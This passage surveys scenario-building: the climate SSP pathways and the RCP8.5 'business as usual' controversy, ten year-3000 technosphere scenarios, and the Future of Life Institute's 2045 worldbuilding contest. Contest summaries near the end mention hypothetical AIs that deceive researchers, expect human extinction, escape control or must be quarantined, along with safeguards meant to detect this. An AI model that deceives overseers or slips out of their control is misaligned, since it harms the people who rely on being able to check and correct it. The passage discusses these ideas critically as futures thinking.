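Climate models need so much computing time that each modelling centre can run only a few scenarios, which gives researchers a practical reason to agree on a small set. If two centres run SSP2-4.5 and get different temperatures, they know the difference comes from their models and not from their assumptions about coal. Thousands of studies of crops, rivers and diseases also use the pathways, so their results can be compared in the same way. Everyone can download the data, and the short labels let a reader in one field recognise a scenario used in another.

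The scenarios also have a group responsible for them, ScenarioMIP, which is part of an international project that coordinates climate modelling. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, relies on the scenarios but doesn't make them. The project works in cycles of six to eight years, timed to fit the IPCC's reports, and revisits the scenarios in each cycle, according to *Factcheck* (McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather, 2026).

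Revising the scenarios involves many people. According to Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios* (2026), the latest revision began in June 2023 with a workshop for about 40 scientists in Reading and another 40 online. Twenty people then joined a steering committee through an open call. More than 80 advisers from around the world and any member of the public could comment on drafts before the final design appeared in April 2026.

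This thoroughness makes the canon slow to update. Researchers finished the SSP scenarios between 2015 and 2017, using historical data that ended in 2015. By the time the IPCC published results from them in 2021, several of the projected years had already passed. The new set starts from emissions data for 2023, which shortens the delay but doesn't remove it.

### How a worst case became business as usual

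The canon's best-known failure began with the scenarios that preceded the SSPs, which were four greenhouse gas pathways without a shared set of social stories. The highest, RCP8.5, assumed no climate policy and an enormous expansion of coal. Its designers published it in 2011 to represent roughly the 90th percentile of no-policy scenarios in the literature, as McSweeney and colleagues explain, so it was high even among futures in which nobody tried to limit emissions.

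Many scientific and popular writers nevertheless called RCP8.5 "business as usual" (Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium, 2021). The mistake is understandable, because a world without climate policy sounds like one that carries on as before. RCP8.5 also looked fairly realistic at first, since global carbon dioxide emissions had grown by 30 per cent and coal use by nearly 50 per cent in the decade before its publication. But emissions then grew more slowly, and over the past decade they have stayed closer to RCP4.5, one of the two middle pathways.

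The label RCP8.5 doesn't indicate how likely the scenario is. The 8.5 refers to radiative forcing, though some readers took it for degrees of warming. Critics judged the scenario's likelihood from its assumptions. In 2017, Ritchie and Dowlatabadi argued that it would require coal use to increase fivefold by the end of the century, which they considered "exceptionally unlikely". In *Emissions*, a 2020 comment in *Nature*, Hausfather and Peters asked their colleagues to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome and argued that more realistic baselines would lead to better policy.

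RCP8.5 had several defenders:

- The climatologist Michael Mann objected on the day the comment appeared. Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the ‘business as usual’ story is misleading*, connects it with an earlier article in which Hausfather expected business as usual to bring about 3 °C of warming, when the usual range was 3 to 5 °C.
- Others argued that RCP8.5 still matched the total of past emissions, whatever was happening to the yearly figure. Critics answered that two of the newer, middling scenarios matched near-term totals much better than SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5.
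- Some pointed out that warming could release more carbon dioxide and methane from nature, so that moderate human emissions might still produce a very hot world.
- Many climate scientists think that researchers need an extreme scenario in any case, to look for dangers that appear only at high temperatures.

In *BAU wow wow* (2020), Gavin Schmidt was happy to drop the term "business as usual" but didn't think doing so would achieve much.

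Most of these replies defend the scenario, whereas Hausfather and Peters were criticizing what people called it. An engineer can test a bridge with a load it will probably never carry without presenting that load as a forecast. The point about natural feedbacks is a good reason to study very hot worlds, but it doesn't make a fivefold increase in coal any more likely.

The name also had consequences. Hausfather estimates that real progress accounts for about 0.7 °C of the roughly 1.7 °C between SSP5-8.5 and the path we are on under present policies, and that the other degree is there because the old scenario was never likely. Anyone who took it for the default would give climate policy and cheap solar power more than twice the credit they deserve. Hausfather is a party to this dispute, and the split depends on what one thinks would have happened without that progress. But Van Vuuren, who has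 led work on the scenarios for years, also told Carbon Brief that RCP8.5 had "never been a likely outcome".

### A lower ceiling and a higher floor

The new set has no scenario like RCP8.5. It also drops the scenarios without any climate policy and starts from the policies of 2025. The scenario names now describe emissions in plain words.

| Scenario | Underlying story | What happens to emissions | Total CO₂, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Warming in 2100 |
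|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | SSP3 | Governments undo climate policy | 3,820 | 3.3 °C |
| High-to-Low | SSP5 | High until mid-century, then deep cuts | 2,566 | 2.8 °C |
| Medium | SSP2 | Present policies continue | 2,814 | 2.9 °C |
| Medium-to-Low | SSP2 | Stronger policies begin after 2040 | 1,757 | 2.3 °C |
| Low | SSP2 | Cuts keep warming likely below 2 °C | 673 | 1.8 °C |
| Low-to-Negative | SSP2 | Late cuts, then huge removals of CO₂ | 384 | 1.7 °C |
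| Very Low | SSP1 | The fastest cuts that seem plausible | 310 | 1.6 °C |

The highest scenarios of the previous three generations all led to warming of between 4.6 and 4.9 °C in Hausfather's comparison. Utrecht University says the top of the range has since fallen because emissions have followed a middling course, renewable energy has become cheap, and some climate policy now exists. The bottom of the range has risen because emissions kept growing when the old low scenarios assumed they would fall. Even the Very Low scenario passes 1.5 °C and returns to around that level only by the end of the century.

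The committee admits that plausibility is subjective, and it refuses to attach probabilities to its scenarios. Van Vuuren and colleagues call a future plausible if its likelihood is more than negligible, which covers everything from a small risk to a near certainty. A critic at AEI, an American think tank, fairly complains that nobody formally assessed plausibility before choosing the "highest plausible" scenario. The committee defends leaving out probabilities on the grounds that estimates depend on methods and judgements that researchers disagree about. But readers who aren't given probabilities tend to supply their own, and they may now treat the Medium scenario as the forecast, although its designers warn that it isn't the most likely outcome.

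Retiring a scenario also proved risky. In May 2026 President Trump announced that the UN's top climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong. Associated Press' *FACT FOCUS* (2026) and Carbon Brief both corrected him. The IPCC had neither created nor retired the scenario, and a worst-case scenario isn't wrong just because the worst doesn't happen. That last point was harder to explain because so many people had spent years calling the scenario "business as usual."

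### The missing futures without growth

A canon can also mislead by leaving something out. In all five SSPs, the world economy keeps growing through 2100. Advocates of degrowth, such as the economic anthropologist Jason Hickel, complain that the standard pathways therefore never show what would happen if rich countries deliberately produced and consumed less.

They think the omission matters because the modellers rely on carbon dioxide removal instead. Every new scenario in which warming peaks and declines depends on it. Very Low removes 655 billion tonnes by 2150, and Low-to-Negative removes 2,360 billion, or about 60 years of today's emissions. Much of this would require technologies still at an early stage. A smaller economy would use less energy, so it might need less removal. Someone choosing among the official scenarios can't compare these options, much as the world assembly in the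 earlier example couldn't plan for digital minds it had never heard of.

Van Vuuren and colleagues don't discuss a future without growth, but they do respond to a related complaint from Hickel and others that many scenarios in the IPCC's reports let global inequalities in income and energy use continue. They answer that the scenario set exists to supply climate models with emissions. They urge other researchers to combine its temperatures with scenarios of fairer societies and to try other kinds of economic model.

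This works for a climate modeller but less well for everyone else, because the stories that come with the official set are the ones most people will see. The committee included the High scenario without considering it likely, so it could include a shrinking economy on the same terms, even if it seems implausible that any government would choose to stop economic growth.

In some ways the new set covers fewer societies than the old one. Four of its seven scenarios use SSP2, and none uses SSP4, the story about inequality. A 2024 update also changed the figures behind the stories. SSP2 now has 9.9 billion people in 2100, a billion more than before. Income per person is 10 to 25 per cent lower than before in most of the pathways, but the researchers still haven't included a pathway without economic growth.

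### What posthuman scenarios could borrow

Short names, public files, outside reviewers and a date for the next revision would all suit a collection of posthuman futures. Its designers could also use the grid to cross kinds of posthuman, such as long-lived people, emulated minds and a lone superintelligence, with kinds of society, such as a world government, rival states, or one like the Culture, whose members are free to leave. Some cells would probably be impossible. For instance, it is hard to see how states could remain rivals under a superintelligence that controls them all. Other cells might contain workable futures that nobody has described.

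Turning such stories into numbers would be much harder for posthuman futures than for climate. Integrated assessment models use decades of measurements of how people farm, travel and heat their homes, and several teams can check one another's results. There is no agreed model for posthumans, and Hanson had to work out his one future by hand. Climate research also has users who can't start work without an agreed set of emissions, while people who write about posthumans can work without sharing assumptions.

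The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, faced a similar problem when it wrote scenarios about advanced AI for policymakers. It took the SSPs as one example to follow, but had no model to produce the numbers. Its team chose nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster. The answers can be combined in 512 ways. The team discarded the combinations it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest, and asked outside experts to challenge the result.

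This kind of judgement can go wrong in the same way as the climate canon. The team left out futures in which anyone can download powerful AI models and no large-scale misuse follows, explaining that it considered them less relevant to policy, not unlikely. Someone who reads the scenarios without that explanation could easily conclude that such models always lead to disaster. The project also ran from August 2024 to April 2025, and even in that time the team had to keep revising its drafts as AI changed, so a cycle of six to eight years would be far too slow for this subject.

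Most posthuman futures also lie beyond the period that the climate stories cover. The new scenarios include emissions up to 2500, but after 2100 these follow simple rules. In the extended version of Medium, for example, emissions fall to zero by 2250, but nobody has worked out who cuts them or what kind of society they live in. Van Vuuren and colleagues explain that uncertainty about society makes the economic models less useful beyond this century. Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024) observe in *Projections of Earth's technosphere* that futures studies has no general method for looking centuries or millennia ahead, so it can't yet fill the gap.

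## Ten scenarios for the next thousand years: systematic generation

Haqq-Misra and colleagues developed their own method for looking a thousand years ahead to help astronomers search for technosignatures. These are signs of technology detectable from a great distance, such as industrial gases in a planet's air. Because Earth is the only planet known to have technology, the researchers worked out ten ways it might look in about the year 3000 and treated each as an example of what a telescope might find elsewhere. One of the ten contains a posthuman civilisation, and another comes close.

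### Kardashev's curve

Astronomers have usually imagined advanced civilisations by extending a growth curve. In 1964 Nikolai Kardashev assumed that humanity's energy use would keep growing by 1 per cent a year. At that rate, energy use grows by a factor of *F* in ln *F* / ln 1.01 years. The Sun gives out about 10¹⁴ times as much power as humanity used at the time, so we would need all of it in about 3,200 years, and the output of 100 billion stars after 5,800 years.

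Kardashev sorted civilisations into three types. Type I was close to Earth's level in 1964, Type II uses all the power of its star, and Type III uses the power of a whole galaxy. Later writers raised Type I to all the energy available on a planet. In the astronomer Carl Sagan's version, each type uses ten billion times as much power as the one below, which puts Earth at about 0.72, according to *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025). That paper describes the scale as crude, because it measures only power, but as having no obvious replacement. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of the field, still uses the scale but treats growth to Type II and beyond as speculative.

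Kardashev saw no reason why growth in energy use should slow down much, but Haqq-Misra and colleagues object that he never asked what people would need the energy for. In a follow-up from January 2025, they add that he wrote during an unusual boom. A projection from the 1970s assumed growth of 7 per cent a year, but the rate has since fallen to around 2 per cent. All the energy we use also ends up as waste heat, whatever its source. Haqq-Misra and colleagues cite an estimate that growth of 1 per cent a year would make Earth uninhabitable in about 1,000 years. A civilisation could spread through space to get rid of the heat, but its territory might then grow much faster than its energy use, whereas many people who apply Kardashev's scale assume that the two grow together.

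### From 5,760 combinations to ten

The researchers replaced the curve with general morphological analysis, which lists the possible combinations of features of the future and rules out the inconsistent ones. In the same way, a chef with two starters, four main courses and two desserts could list all 16 possible meals and cross out the ones that don't go together. The first table describes global society.

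| Factor | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Economy | Scarcity, or abundance of most resources |
| Politics | Rule by one, by few, by all, or by none |
| Society | Hierarchical, or distributed (people deal with one another as equals) |

This also gives 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 combinations. To check consistency, the researchers scored each of the 20 possible pairs of values from 0 (inconsistent) to 3 (highly consistent). They kept only the combinations in which every pair scored at least 2.

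They rejected rule by one together with a distributed society, since power can't be both in a single person's hands and spread evenly. That removed two of the 16 combinations, one with scarcity and one with abundance. They kept the combination of scarcity, rule by few and hierarchy, which is most like the present world and so is clearly possible. The only others they kept were scarcity with a single ruler and a hierarchy, and abundance with rule by all and a distributed society.

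A second table covers technology and has five factors:

- how far technology and the living world overlap (five values)
- how many centres technology has in space (four values)
- whether it evolves piecemeal or somebody designs it as a whole (two values)
- whether the most advanced technology links people to nature, links people to other technology, or works without people (three values)
- how small its connected parts are (three values)

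These give 360 combinations and 113 pairs. This time only pairs with the top score passed, which left 11 combinations. None of them was a "steampunk" world, in which all the connected machinery is large enough to see. The researchers then merged similar results into six groups. For instance, they combined four futures in which designed technology is completely separate from the living world, because these differed only in how many centres the technology had and whether it could run itself.

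Finally, they matched the three societies with the 11 technologies. They gave each a "myth", a short phrase for what drives the civilisation, such as "survival of the fittest", and asked whether the two myths were compatible. Of the 33 pairings, 16 passed, and merging the similar ones left ten scenarios out of the original 5,760 combinations. This is the hardest step for an outsider to repeat, since two people could easily disagree about whether "pure democracy" goes with "simplicity". (The researchers decided that it doesn't.)

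Anthropic's language model Claude wrote arguments for and against each pair, and later a first description of each world. Some of its assessments were wrong, and the researchers made the final decisions.

### How needs become pollution

The next step is worldbuilding, because a list of values doesn't show what anybody has built. All ten worlds share five assumptions: humans still exist, they are still one species, no other animal on Earth has technology, no aliens have interfered, and 1,000 years have passed. The researchers wrote a history leading from the present to each world, chose which planets and moons people use, and gave each a population.

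They then asked how people in each place meet nine needs, taken from the work of Manfred Max-Neef: subsistence, protection, affection, understanding, participation, leisure, creation, identity and freedom. They answered this for the first two needs in every world, and for the others where necessary, mainly when people met them by building something. The answers determined how much land went to farms, cities and wilderness, which determined what a distant astronomer could detect.

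In *Big Brother is Watching*, for example, a single autocrat rations resources. Factories in the cities make all the food, so there is no farming or farm pollution. Built-up land covers 31 per cent of Earth's surface, about 155 times the share that cities cover now, while the population is three or four times as large. The researchers averaged these two ratios to estimate that industrial pollution is 79 times today's. Human activity has so far raised carbon dioxide by 140 parts per million, from 280 to 420. Multiplying that increase by 79 gives roughly 11,000 parts per million, enough that people have to block some sunlight to stop the planet from overheating uncontrollably.

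A critic can challenge any link in this chain, which is an advantage over a novel. The last link is the weakest, because it depends on industry in the year 3000 emitting the same mixture of gases as today's industry.

### The ten worlds

| Scenario | Who rules | Where technology extends | Population | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Big Brother is Watching* | One | Venus to Neptune | 30 billion | Grows 0.12% a year |
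| *Wild West* | Few | Earth to the asteroid belt | 100 billion | Grows 0.26% a year |
| *Golden Age* | All | Venus to Neptune | 10 billion | Stable |
| *Living with the Land* | Few | Earth | 400 million | Collapsed, then stable |
| *Transhumanism* | All | Venus to the Kuiper belt | 40 billion | Stable |
| *Sword of Damocles* | Few | Venus to the Kuiper belt | 200 billion | Grows 0.35% a year |
| *Restoration* | All | Earth | 4 billion | Collapsed, then stable |
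| *Ouroboros* | Few | Earth and the Moon | 30 billion | Grows and collapses by turns |
| *Deus Ex Machina* | All | The whole solar system | 200 trillion | Grows 0.98% a year |
| *Out of Eden* | All | The whole solar system | 30 billion | Stable |

Of the ten worlds, three are stable without growth, two have collapsed and then settled down, one oscillates, and four are still growing. Only *Deus Ex Machina* grows at close to Kardashev's 1 per cent, fast enough to lead to expansion between the stars. In this world, conscious AIs have left Earth and are rebuilding the other planets. They have given the humans who stayed behind a few machines that meet all their needs without harming nature.

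The researchers note that the only rapid growth in their set comes from machines, not people. They calculated energy use by multiplying each population by 75 billion joules a year, enough for one person to live well today. The growth rates in the table therefore reflect population growth, and the rate for *Deus Ex Machina* depends on assuming that an AI uses as much energy as a comfortable human. If each AI needed a thousandth as much, the 200 trillion AIs would use about as much energy as the 200 billion people in *Sword of Damocles*, and the growth rate would be less than 0.4 per cent.

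The ten worlds also separate territory from energy. Haqq-Misra and colleagues reinterpret Kardashev's scale as a ceiling on how much starlight a civilisation can collect within a given radius. If *R* is the radius in metres, the most energy it can collect in a year is roughly

*E* = 10^13.4 × *R*^1.5 joules

Earth today uses about one part in 700 of its energy ceiling. *Deus Ex Machina* uses far more energy but extends so much further that it uses only about one part in 200 million of its own ceiling. Even the fastest-growing world therefore has the territory of a Type II civilisation but far less power.

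In *Transhumanism*, resources are abundant, rule is shared, and technology has absorbed the living world. People have redesigned nature to suit their taste, and molecular-scale engineering covers 90 per cent of the surfaces of Earth and Mars. They have made Mars habitable with artificial greenhouse gases and are working on Venus, where they have cut the surface temperature from about 467 °C to about 200 °C and the atmospheric pressure by two thirds. They mine the Kuiper belt and live on the moons of the giant planets. Nobody on Earth or Mars lacks resources, although the whole civilisation uses only about five times as much energy as we do. People also send radio signals to other stars, in keeping with their search for "cosmic consciousness".

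The study's summary contains much less about the transhumans themselves. "Enthusiasts" are eager to merge with "biosynthetic enhancements", which suggests that other people decline. The summary doesn't cover how long the enhanced live, what they can think or feel that we can't, or how they get on with everybody else, so we can't tell whether they are posthuman by Bostrom's definition. The AIs of *Deus Ex Machina* are a clearer case, although the name *Transhumanism* sounds more promising. A later paper on the same scenarios describes *Transhumanism* as "post-biological", which is hard to reconcile with people who redesign nature because they like looking at it.

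### Civilisations that look like wilderness

Astronomers can identify the gases in a planet's air by splitting its light into a spectrum. In Haqq-Misra and colleagues' calculations, Earth has the same spectrum in the scenarios *Transhumanism*, *Deus Ex Machina* and *Out of Eden* as it had before farming. In the first, people clean the air. In the other two, heavy technology has moved elsewhere in the solar system, and what remains on Earth leaves no trace in the atmosphere. An astronomer who discovered such a planet might report that it had life but no technology, even though machines occupied most of the worlds around it.

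The researchers gave all three worlds the same clean air, so their spectra had to match. The result is still a good counterexample to the idea that the most advanced civilisations must be the easiest to detect, and someone who only extended Kardashev's curve would probably have missed it.

In December 2025, Haqq-Misra and colleagues published a study of which telescopes could detect each world. The Habitable Worlds Observatory, a space telescope that NASA hopes to launch in the 2040s, might detect the city lights of *Transhumanism*, and radio telescopes might detect its signals, although its atmosphere would not reveal the civilisation. The estimate for the lights is tentative and assumes sodium street lamps, which people able to redesign a biosphere may no longer use. The other two worlds would stay hidden until astronomers could use the Sun's gravity as a lens, with a telescope about 1,000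 times as far from the Sun as Earth is. In three days, it could make an image 128 pixels wide, enough to show that an entire planet had been rebuilt.

### What the tables leave out

The choice of factors determines which scenarios the method can generate. Neither table has a row for kinds of mind, so *Golden Age* would be classified the same way whether its inhabitants were Hanson's copied workers or Roden's descendants without language. The researchers could add a factor with four values, such as unaltered people, long-lived people, copied minds and minds unlike ours. That would raise the number of combinations from 5,760 to 23,040, which the consistency check would again reduce.

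But the check can also remove futures that we ought to consider. In all three surviving societies, abundance goes with shared power and scarcity with concentrated power. So none of the ten worlds has a lone superintelligence that keeps humans in comfort, or a few owners whose robots support everybody else, and none is poor but democratic. The first two are among the futures that worry people most. The researchers were judging worldwide averages and allowed for regional differences later, but a planner who used only their list would miss these cases. Someone filling in a similar table in the year 1000 might have crossed out a huge country with an elected government.

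The researchers compared the factors only with one another, so a world can pass the check and still be physically impossible. *Deus Ex Machina* has spacecraft that travel faster than light, which most physicists think nothing can do. Convenience also affected the number of scenarios. The researchers used a stricter standard for technology than for society and merged similar results partly to keep the work manageable.

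The shared assumptions exclude extinction and any split into several species. Excluding extinction makes sense for a study of how people and their technology shape each other, though dead civilisations might leave detectable ruins. An earlier project included it. *Very Long-Range Scenarios* (Glenn and Gordon, 2012) describes how a panel of experts considered what might affect humanity over 100, 500 and 1,000 years. The Millennium Project's *Millennium 3000 Scenarios* lists the six resulting stories, including "End of Humanity and the Rise of Phoenix". Haqq-Misra and colleagues were therefore not the first to write scenarios for the year 3000. They make the narrower and more useful claim to be the first to produce consistent projections of technology that far ahead while recording the premises behind each step.

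The ban on new species is a more serious limitation in a collection of posthuman futures, because it rules out Stapledon's successive species and Bernal's divided humanity. The list of needs has a similar effect, because Max-Neef thought human needs were universal and constant. Starting from constant needs is a good way to work out what people will build to eat and stay safe, but not what a being with different needs would want. The researchers admit that the approach may not work a million years ahead, but in *Deus Ex Machina* it already has to deal with trillions of AIs after only a thousand.

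### Letting the worlds collapse

In April 2026, Celia Blanco, Haqq-Misra and colleagues tested how long each world might last. In their simulation, a civilisation starts with a stock of resources and uses up a fixed amount every year. It collapses when the stock runs out or a random disaster strikes. It then lies dormant for some decades and starts again with part of its original stock.

*Living with the Land*, whose people live by crafts and simple tools, starts with 600 units and uses 2.5 a year, so it collapses after 240 years. After a century of dormancy, it restarts with 60 units, which last only 24 years. This cycle then repeats, so the civilisation is active for about 38 per cent of the 1,000 years. Yet the original study had called this world sustainable in the long term. The results differ mainly because the researchers, oddly, gave this low-impact society the fastest rate of depletion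 of all ten.

*Transhumanism* has enough resources for 25,000 years, so only disasters threaten it. The researchers set the probability of a disaster at 0.05 per cent a year, which gives a 61 per cent chance (0.9995^1000) of avoiding one for all 1,000 years. As one would expect, the civilisation survived without a collapse in about two thirds of the 200 simulated runs. *Golden Age* and *Out of Eden* never collapsed, because they use up nothing and face no disasters. The other seven scenarios collapsed in every run.

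The researchers say they assumed these numbers rather than measured them, so we can't use the simulation to determine which future is safest. It is more useful for comparing remedies within a world. In most of the seven worlds that always collapsed, the greatest improvements came from using resources more slowly and preserving more of them through a collapse. The researchers connect preserving resources with seed banks and collections of the basic knowledge survivors would need to rebuild.

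So far, the scenarios' clearest use is in planning telescope searches. The researchers' public website, Project Janus, gives each scenario a memorable name and a paragraph of description. The scenarios' reach is modest, with seven articles listed under the site's *Press & Interviews* between September 2024 and May 2026, four of them in the same space magazine. The El País headline was "Stable utopias are the least likely scenarios", although the original study gives no probabilities and the two most utopian worlds are the ones that never collapse in the simulation.

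Project Janus also asks the public to invent objects from these worlds, which adds some of the details of daily life that the tables lack. One contribution is a doll that makes a child's room look like a wild landscape. Another is the handwritten journal of a ten-year-old girl practising a historical language called Modern English.

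## An open contest: the Future of Life Institute's worlds of 2045

In January 2022 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, asked the public to design whole worlds set in 2045. Each world had to be hopeful but believable, with people living alongside AGI. The rules kept these worlds fairly close to ours, but some still reached the posthuman stage, including the winner, in which people upload their minds and build huge structures around the Sun.

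### The rules and the prizes

The organisers thought the media mostly show dystopias and that far too little effort goes into imagining a good future with AGI. They wanted to encourage more positive thinking, find ideas for policies and projects, meet collaborators outside their usual circles, and improve how they talk about risk. They had some reason to hope for policy ideas, because several of the institute's initiatives had started at a worldbuilding event in 2019.

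Every world had to follow the same ground rules:

- AGI has existed for at least five years.
- Technology is advancing rapidly, and AI is transforming the world sector by sector.
- The United States, the European Union and China keep an uneasy balance of power, while India, Africa and South America are rising.
- There have been no major wars or other global catastrophes.
- The world isn't dystopian, and its future looks bright.

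Each entry had four parts. The first was a timeline with at least two events and one statistic for every year from 2022 to 2045, so entrants had to describe the path to their future, which the Culture novels lack. The second was a pair of short stories about a day in somebody's life in 2045, the kind of ordinary day missing from *Deep Utopia*. The third was a set of answers to 14 questions, such as how the world avoided an AI arms race and how long the richest 1 per cent and the poorest 20 per cent live. The fourth was an original picture, film or piece of music.

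The institute offered the winner $20,000, two runners-up $10,000 each, five third-placed entries $2,000 each, and another ten entries $1,000 each. Judges could also give up to five extra prizes of $2,000. With all five, the prizes add up to $70,000, but they grew with team size, and a team of five would get double. The institute advertised a total of up to $100,000 and doesn't appear to have published what it paid.

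According to the Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition* page, 144 teams entered, with 352 members from 44 countries. The institute paid at most $100,000 in prizes, or about $700 per world. Reviewers screened the entries, the public could comment on the 20 finalists, and judges ranked them. Jones (2022) announced the results on 1 July in the *FLI June 2022 Newsletter*.

*To Light*, by Mako Yass, won first prize. The institute had announced only two second prizes, but it has since described three entries as second-place winners: *Core Central*, *Peace Through Prophecy* and *Crossing Points*. The third-place winners include *Hall of Mirrors* and *Digital Nations*.

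### One AI for everybody

Yass, a programmer and philosopher from Auckland, worked alone. In his *Imagine* interview with the institute, he says he entered because others had called the rules impossible to meet and he saw flaws in their argument.

His story depends on a safety test. Researchers learn to read what an AI system knows by bypassing the part that communicates with people, which makes it much harder for the system to deceive them. They might find that a new system expects humans to be extinct within 50 years of its release. The shock leads countries to form a global alliance, whose researchers build one safe AGI in secure virtual spaces. Virtual reality helps, because by 2037 the average user wears a light headset for almost 90 per cent of their waking hours and can meet someone from a rival organisation as easily as a colleague. The AGI wants what humans want, so it hands control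 back to them and eventually merges with them.

By 2045, drones shaped like doves are giving out Brightmoss, a living medicine that cures most diseases and greatly extends life. A process called tempering moves a person's mind into a stronger, more flexible form. Everyone owns an equal share of humanity's future resources. A few people refuse Brightmoss and live in simpler communities, and most of the remaining drama comes from attempts to persuade them otherwise.

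Seven researchers at two Cambridge centres, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, created *Core Central*. CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) calls the world "Meraki" and describes a main AI that runs on a supercomputer under Antarctica. This AI directs a hierarchy of "Cores" responsible for continents, regions and fields such as health. Because signals take time to travel, each Core makes many decisions on its own. Most people deal only with friendly "Avatars" that work as teachers, doctors and diplomats.

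The path is less dramatic than in *To Light*. Several AI systems get out of control, and funding for alignment research, which is work on making AI pursue what people want, rises sharply from the late 2020s. AGI arrives around 2040, its design based on the general wiring of the human brain. Governments that let the Cores help them can offer their people visibly better lives, so their neighbours join too. By 2043 every government uses the system, and in 2045 the world is about to vote on becoming a single state. The ground rules require separate great powers, and the scenario meets that requirement only because the vote hasn't happened yet.

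| | *To Light* | *Core Central* |
|---|---|---|
| What unites countries | Fear of a disaster that tests have revealed | The benefits of joining |
| Who controls AI | Humans, who merge with it | One system with many semi-independent parts, which humans help to monitor |
| Main safeguard | Reading what an AI expects before releasing it | Checking what an AI intends to do, then a UN agency with about 10,000 human staff |
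| Who is posthuman by 2045 | People with tempered minds | Mainly the AIs, though people live longer |
| Who objects | People who refuse Brightmoss | People who want their own local AI |

The two worlds have different plots, but in both of them humanity avoids a conflict between AGIs by having only one. John Burden of the Cambridge team explains in the team's *Imagine* interview that two AGIs could end up fighting over how to help humanity even if their ideas differed only slightly. He expects Core Central to treat a Core that develops dangerous aims rather like a cancer and remove it. He is also uneasy about the power gap between countries that join and countries that don't, which could leave a government unable to refuse in practice, even if it is free to in theory.

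Both also borrow from fiction. Burden and his colleague Henry Shevlin name the Culture as an inspiration, and Yass names Palmer's *Terra Ignota*, where he had already read about drones like his doves. Contestants draw on the futures they know, so even an open contest partly reuses the existing stock of scenarios.

Other finalists add more variety. In *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest*, Wagner recommends a Kenyan team's world, in which digital nations replace today's political divisions, and a four-page comic about a society that chooses its government by lot and uses AI to talk with animals. But even the most imaginative entry gives little detail about its posthuman part. Yass admits he has no concrete idea how tempering works and doubts that anyone today could know.

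### Hope or wishful thinking

*Hall of Mirrors* describes a world in which limited AI systems do most office work and people live in separate media bubbles. DeepMind keeps the only AGI, Siren, in strict quarantine, and even people who listen to its music must be screened and monitored. Michael Vassar, who led the team behind this world, is its frankest critic. In his *Imagine* interview, he calls it "extremely contrived" for AGI to arrive this early and for people to handle it carefully enough to have more than a fraction of a per cent chance of survival.

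He needed so much luck because the rules required AGI by 2040. His best guess is that AGI will come much later and that humanity will survive for that reason. In his scenario, he tried to avoid assumptions with less than about a 10 per cent chance of being true, but three independent assumptions at that limit would have only a one in 1,000 chance of all being true.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, had warned about this problem in the comments on the contest's announcement. He argued that whether the future goes well depends partly on things we can't change, such as how hard alignment turns out to be, and that entrants who have to reach a good ending will tacitly assume that all of these are favorable. He compared the contest to asking people in January 2020 for hopeful stories about COVID. They would have imagined a milder virus and better masks, and a government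 that planned around their stories might have imposed lockdowns harsh enough to ruin livelihoods but too weak to stop the disease.

Kokotajlo thought a hopeful plan could be extremely difficult to carry out and still be worth describing, because people can work towards something difficult. He wanted the organisers to tell entrants to keep the background realistic and let good outcomes come only from people's actions. One of the organisers agreed that good outcomes are more interesting when they come from "agency rather than luck" and said they would consider adjusting the rules. The ground rules on the contest page still contain no such instruction.

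Both of the leading worlds only partly meet Kokotajlo's standard. People could choose to form the alliance in *To Light* or to spend on alignment as in *Core Central*. But Yass's world also depends on a test that can read a machine's expectations, and the Cambridge team's depends on a way to check a machine's intentions. Nobody knows whether either can be done reliably. Burden says the team wanted an AI that at least tries to do the right thing, and then hoped it would be capable enough to succeed.

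Jackson Wagner, the finalist who wrote the guide to the other entries, admits to a different kind of wishful thinking. In his world, prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, help governments make wiser decisions, and he made their adoption look effortless. The contest's demand for hope evidently didn't make entrants cheerful about everything, since many of the other entries were gloomier about big corporations and the climate than Wagner expected. But it let many entrants skip the problem of alignment, which they didn't seem to realise was difficult.

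Other commenters thought the ground rules contradicted one another, because if superintelligence followed AGI within a couple of years, the world of 2045 would not still have three familiar great powers and an economy that changes one sector at a time. An organiser replied that the team had wanted a scenario that was "interesting (AGI) but not too interesting", and had changed one thing while keeping the rest of the world much as it is. He noted that forecasters on the website Metaculus gave about a 20 per cent chance that superintelligence would take more than five years to follow AGI. On that forecast the rules are possible, but if superintelligence would overturn the familiar world, they have at most about a one in five chance of holding.

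The organisers made their general case in *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI's Worldbuilding Contest* (2022). Aguirre expects the real 2045 to differ from every entry, but thinks a society with a goal gets closer to that goal than a society without one, even if it never reaches it. He compares humanity to a parent, who has to imagine accidents to prevent them but would raise a child badly by imagining nothing else. This is a reasonable defence of asking for hopeful worlds, but it doesn't help people who want to use the entries for policy work out which parts are goals to pursue and which are strokes of luck.

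### What became of the entries

The Future of Life Institute put the winning worlds on a website and discussed them in an eight-part podcast, *Imagine A World*, in 2023. It says in the series that it doesn't endorse any of the worlds' ideas. A year or two later, the five episodes with available figures had between 31 and 241 plays each on one hosting site. Those figures probably leave out many listeners on Spotify, Apple Podcasts and YouTube, but they don't suggest that people can now mention *Core Central* without explaining it.

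The organisers had also hoped to reach people through film and television. In June 2022 the group Hollywood, Health and Society was accepting scripts for a contest it ran with the institute and a writers' union. Entrants had to write the first episode of a television series set in a good and achievable future.

There are few later references to the entries. The copy of Wagner's guide on a forum reader lists nine later posts and comments that link to it, all on forums popular with people interested in effective altruism, AI risk or progress. They include two announcements of the podcast and a request for science fiction recommendations. There is no sign that any government or international body has used one of the worlds, or that the institute based a campaign on one, although it held the contest partly to get policy ideas.

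That often happens with such exercises, according to Lara Mani, who brought the Cambridge team together and studies how to communicate catastrophic risks. She says that before COVID, the people who ran pandemic exercises made plenty of recommendations that governments often failed to adopt.

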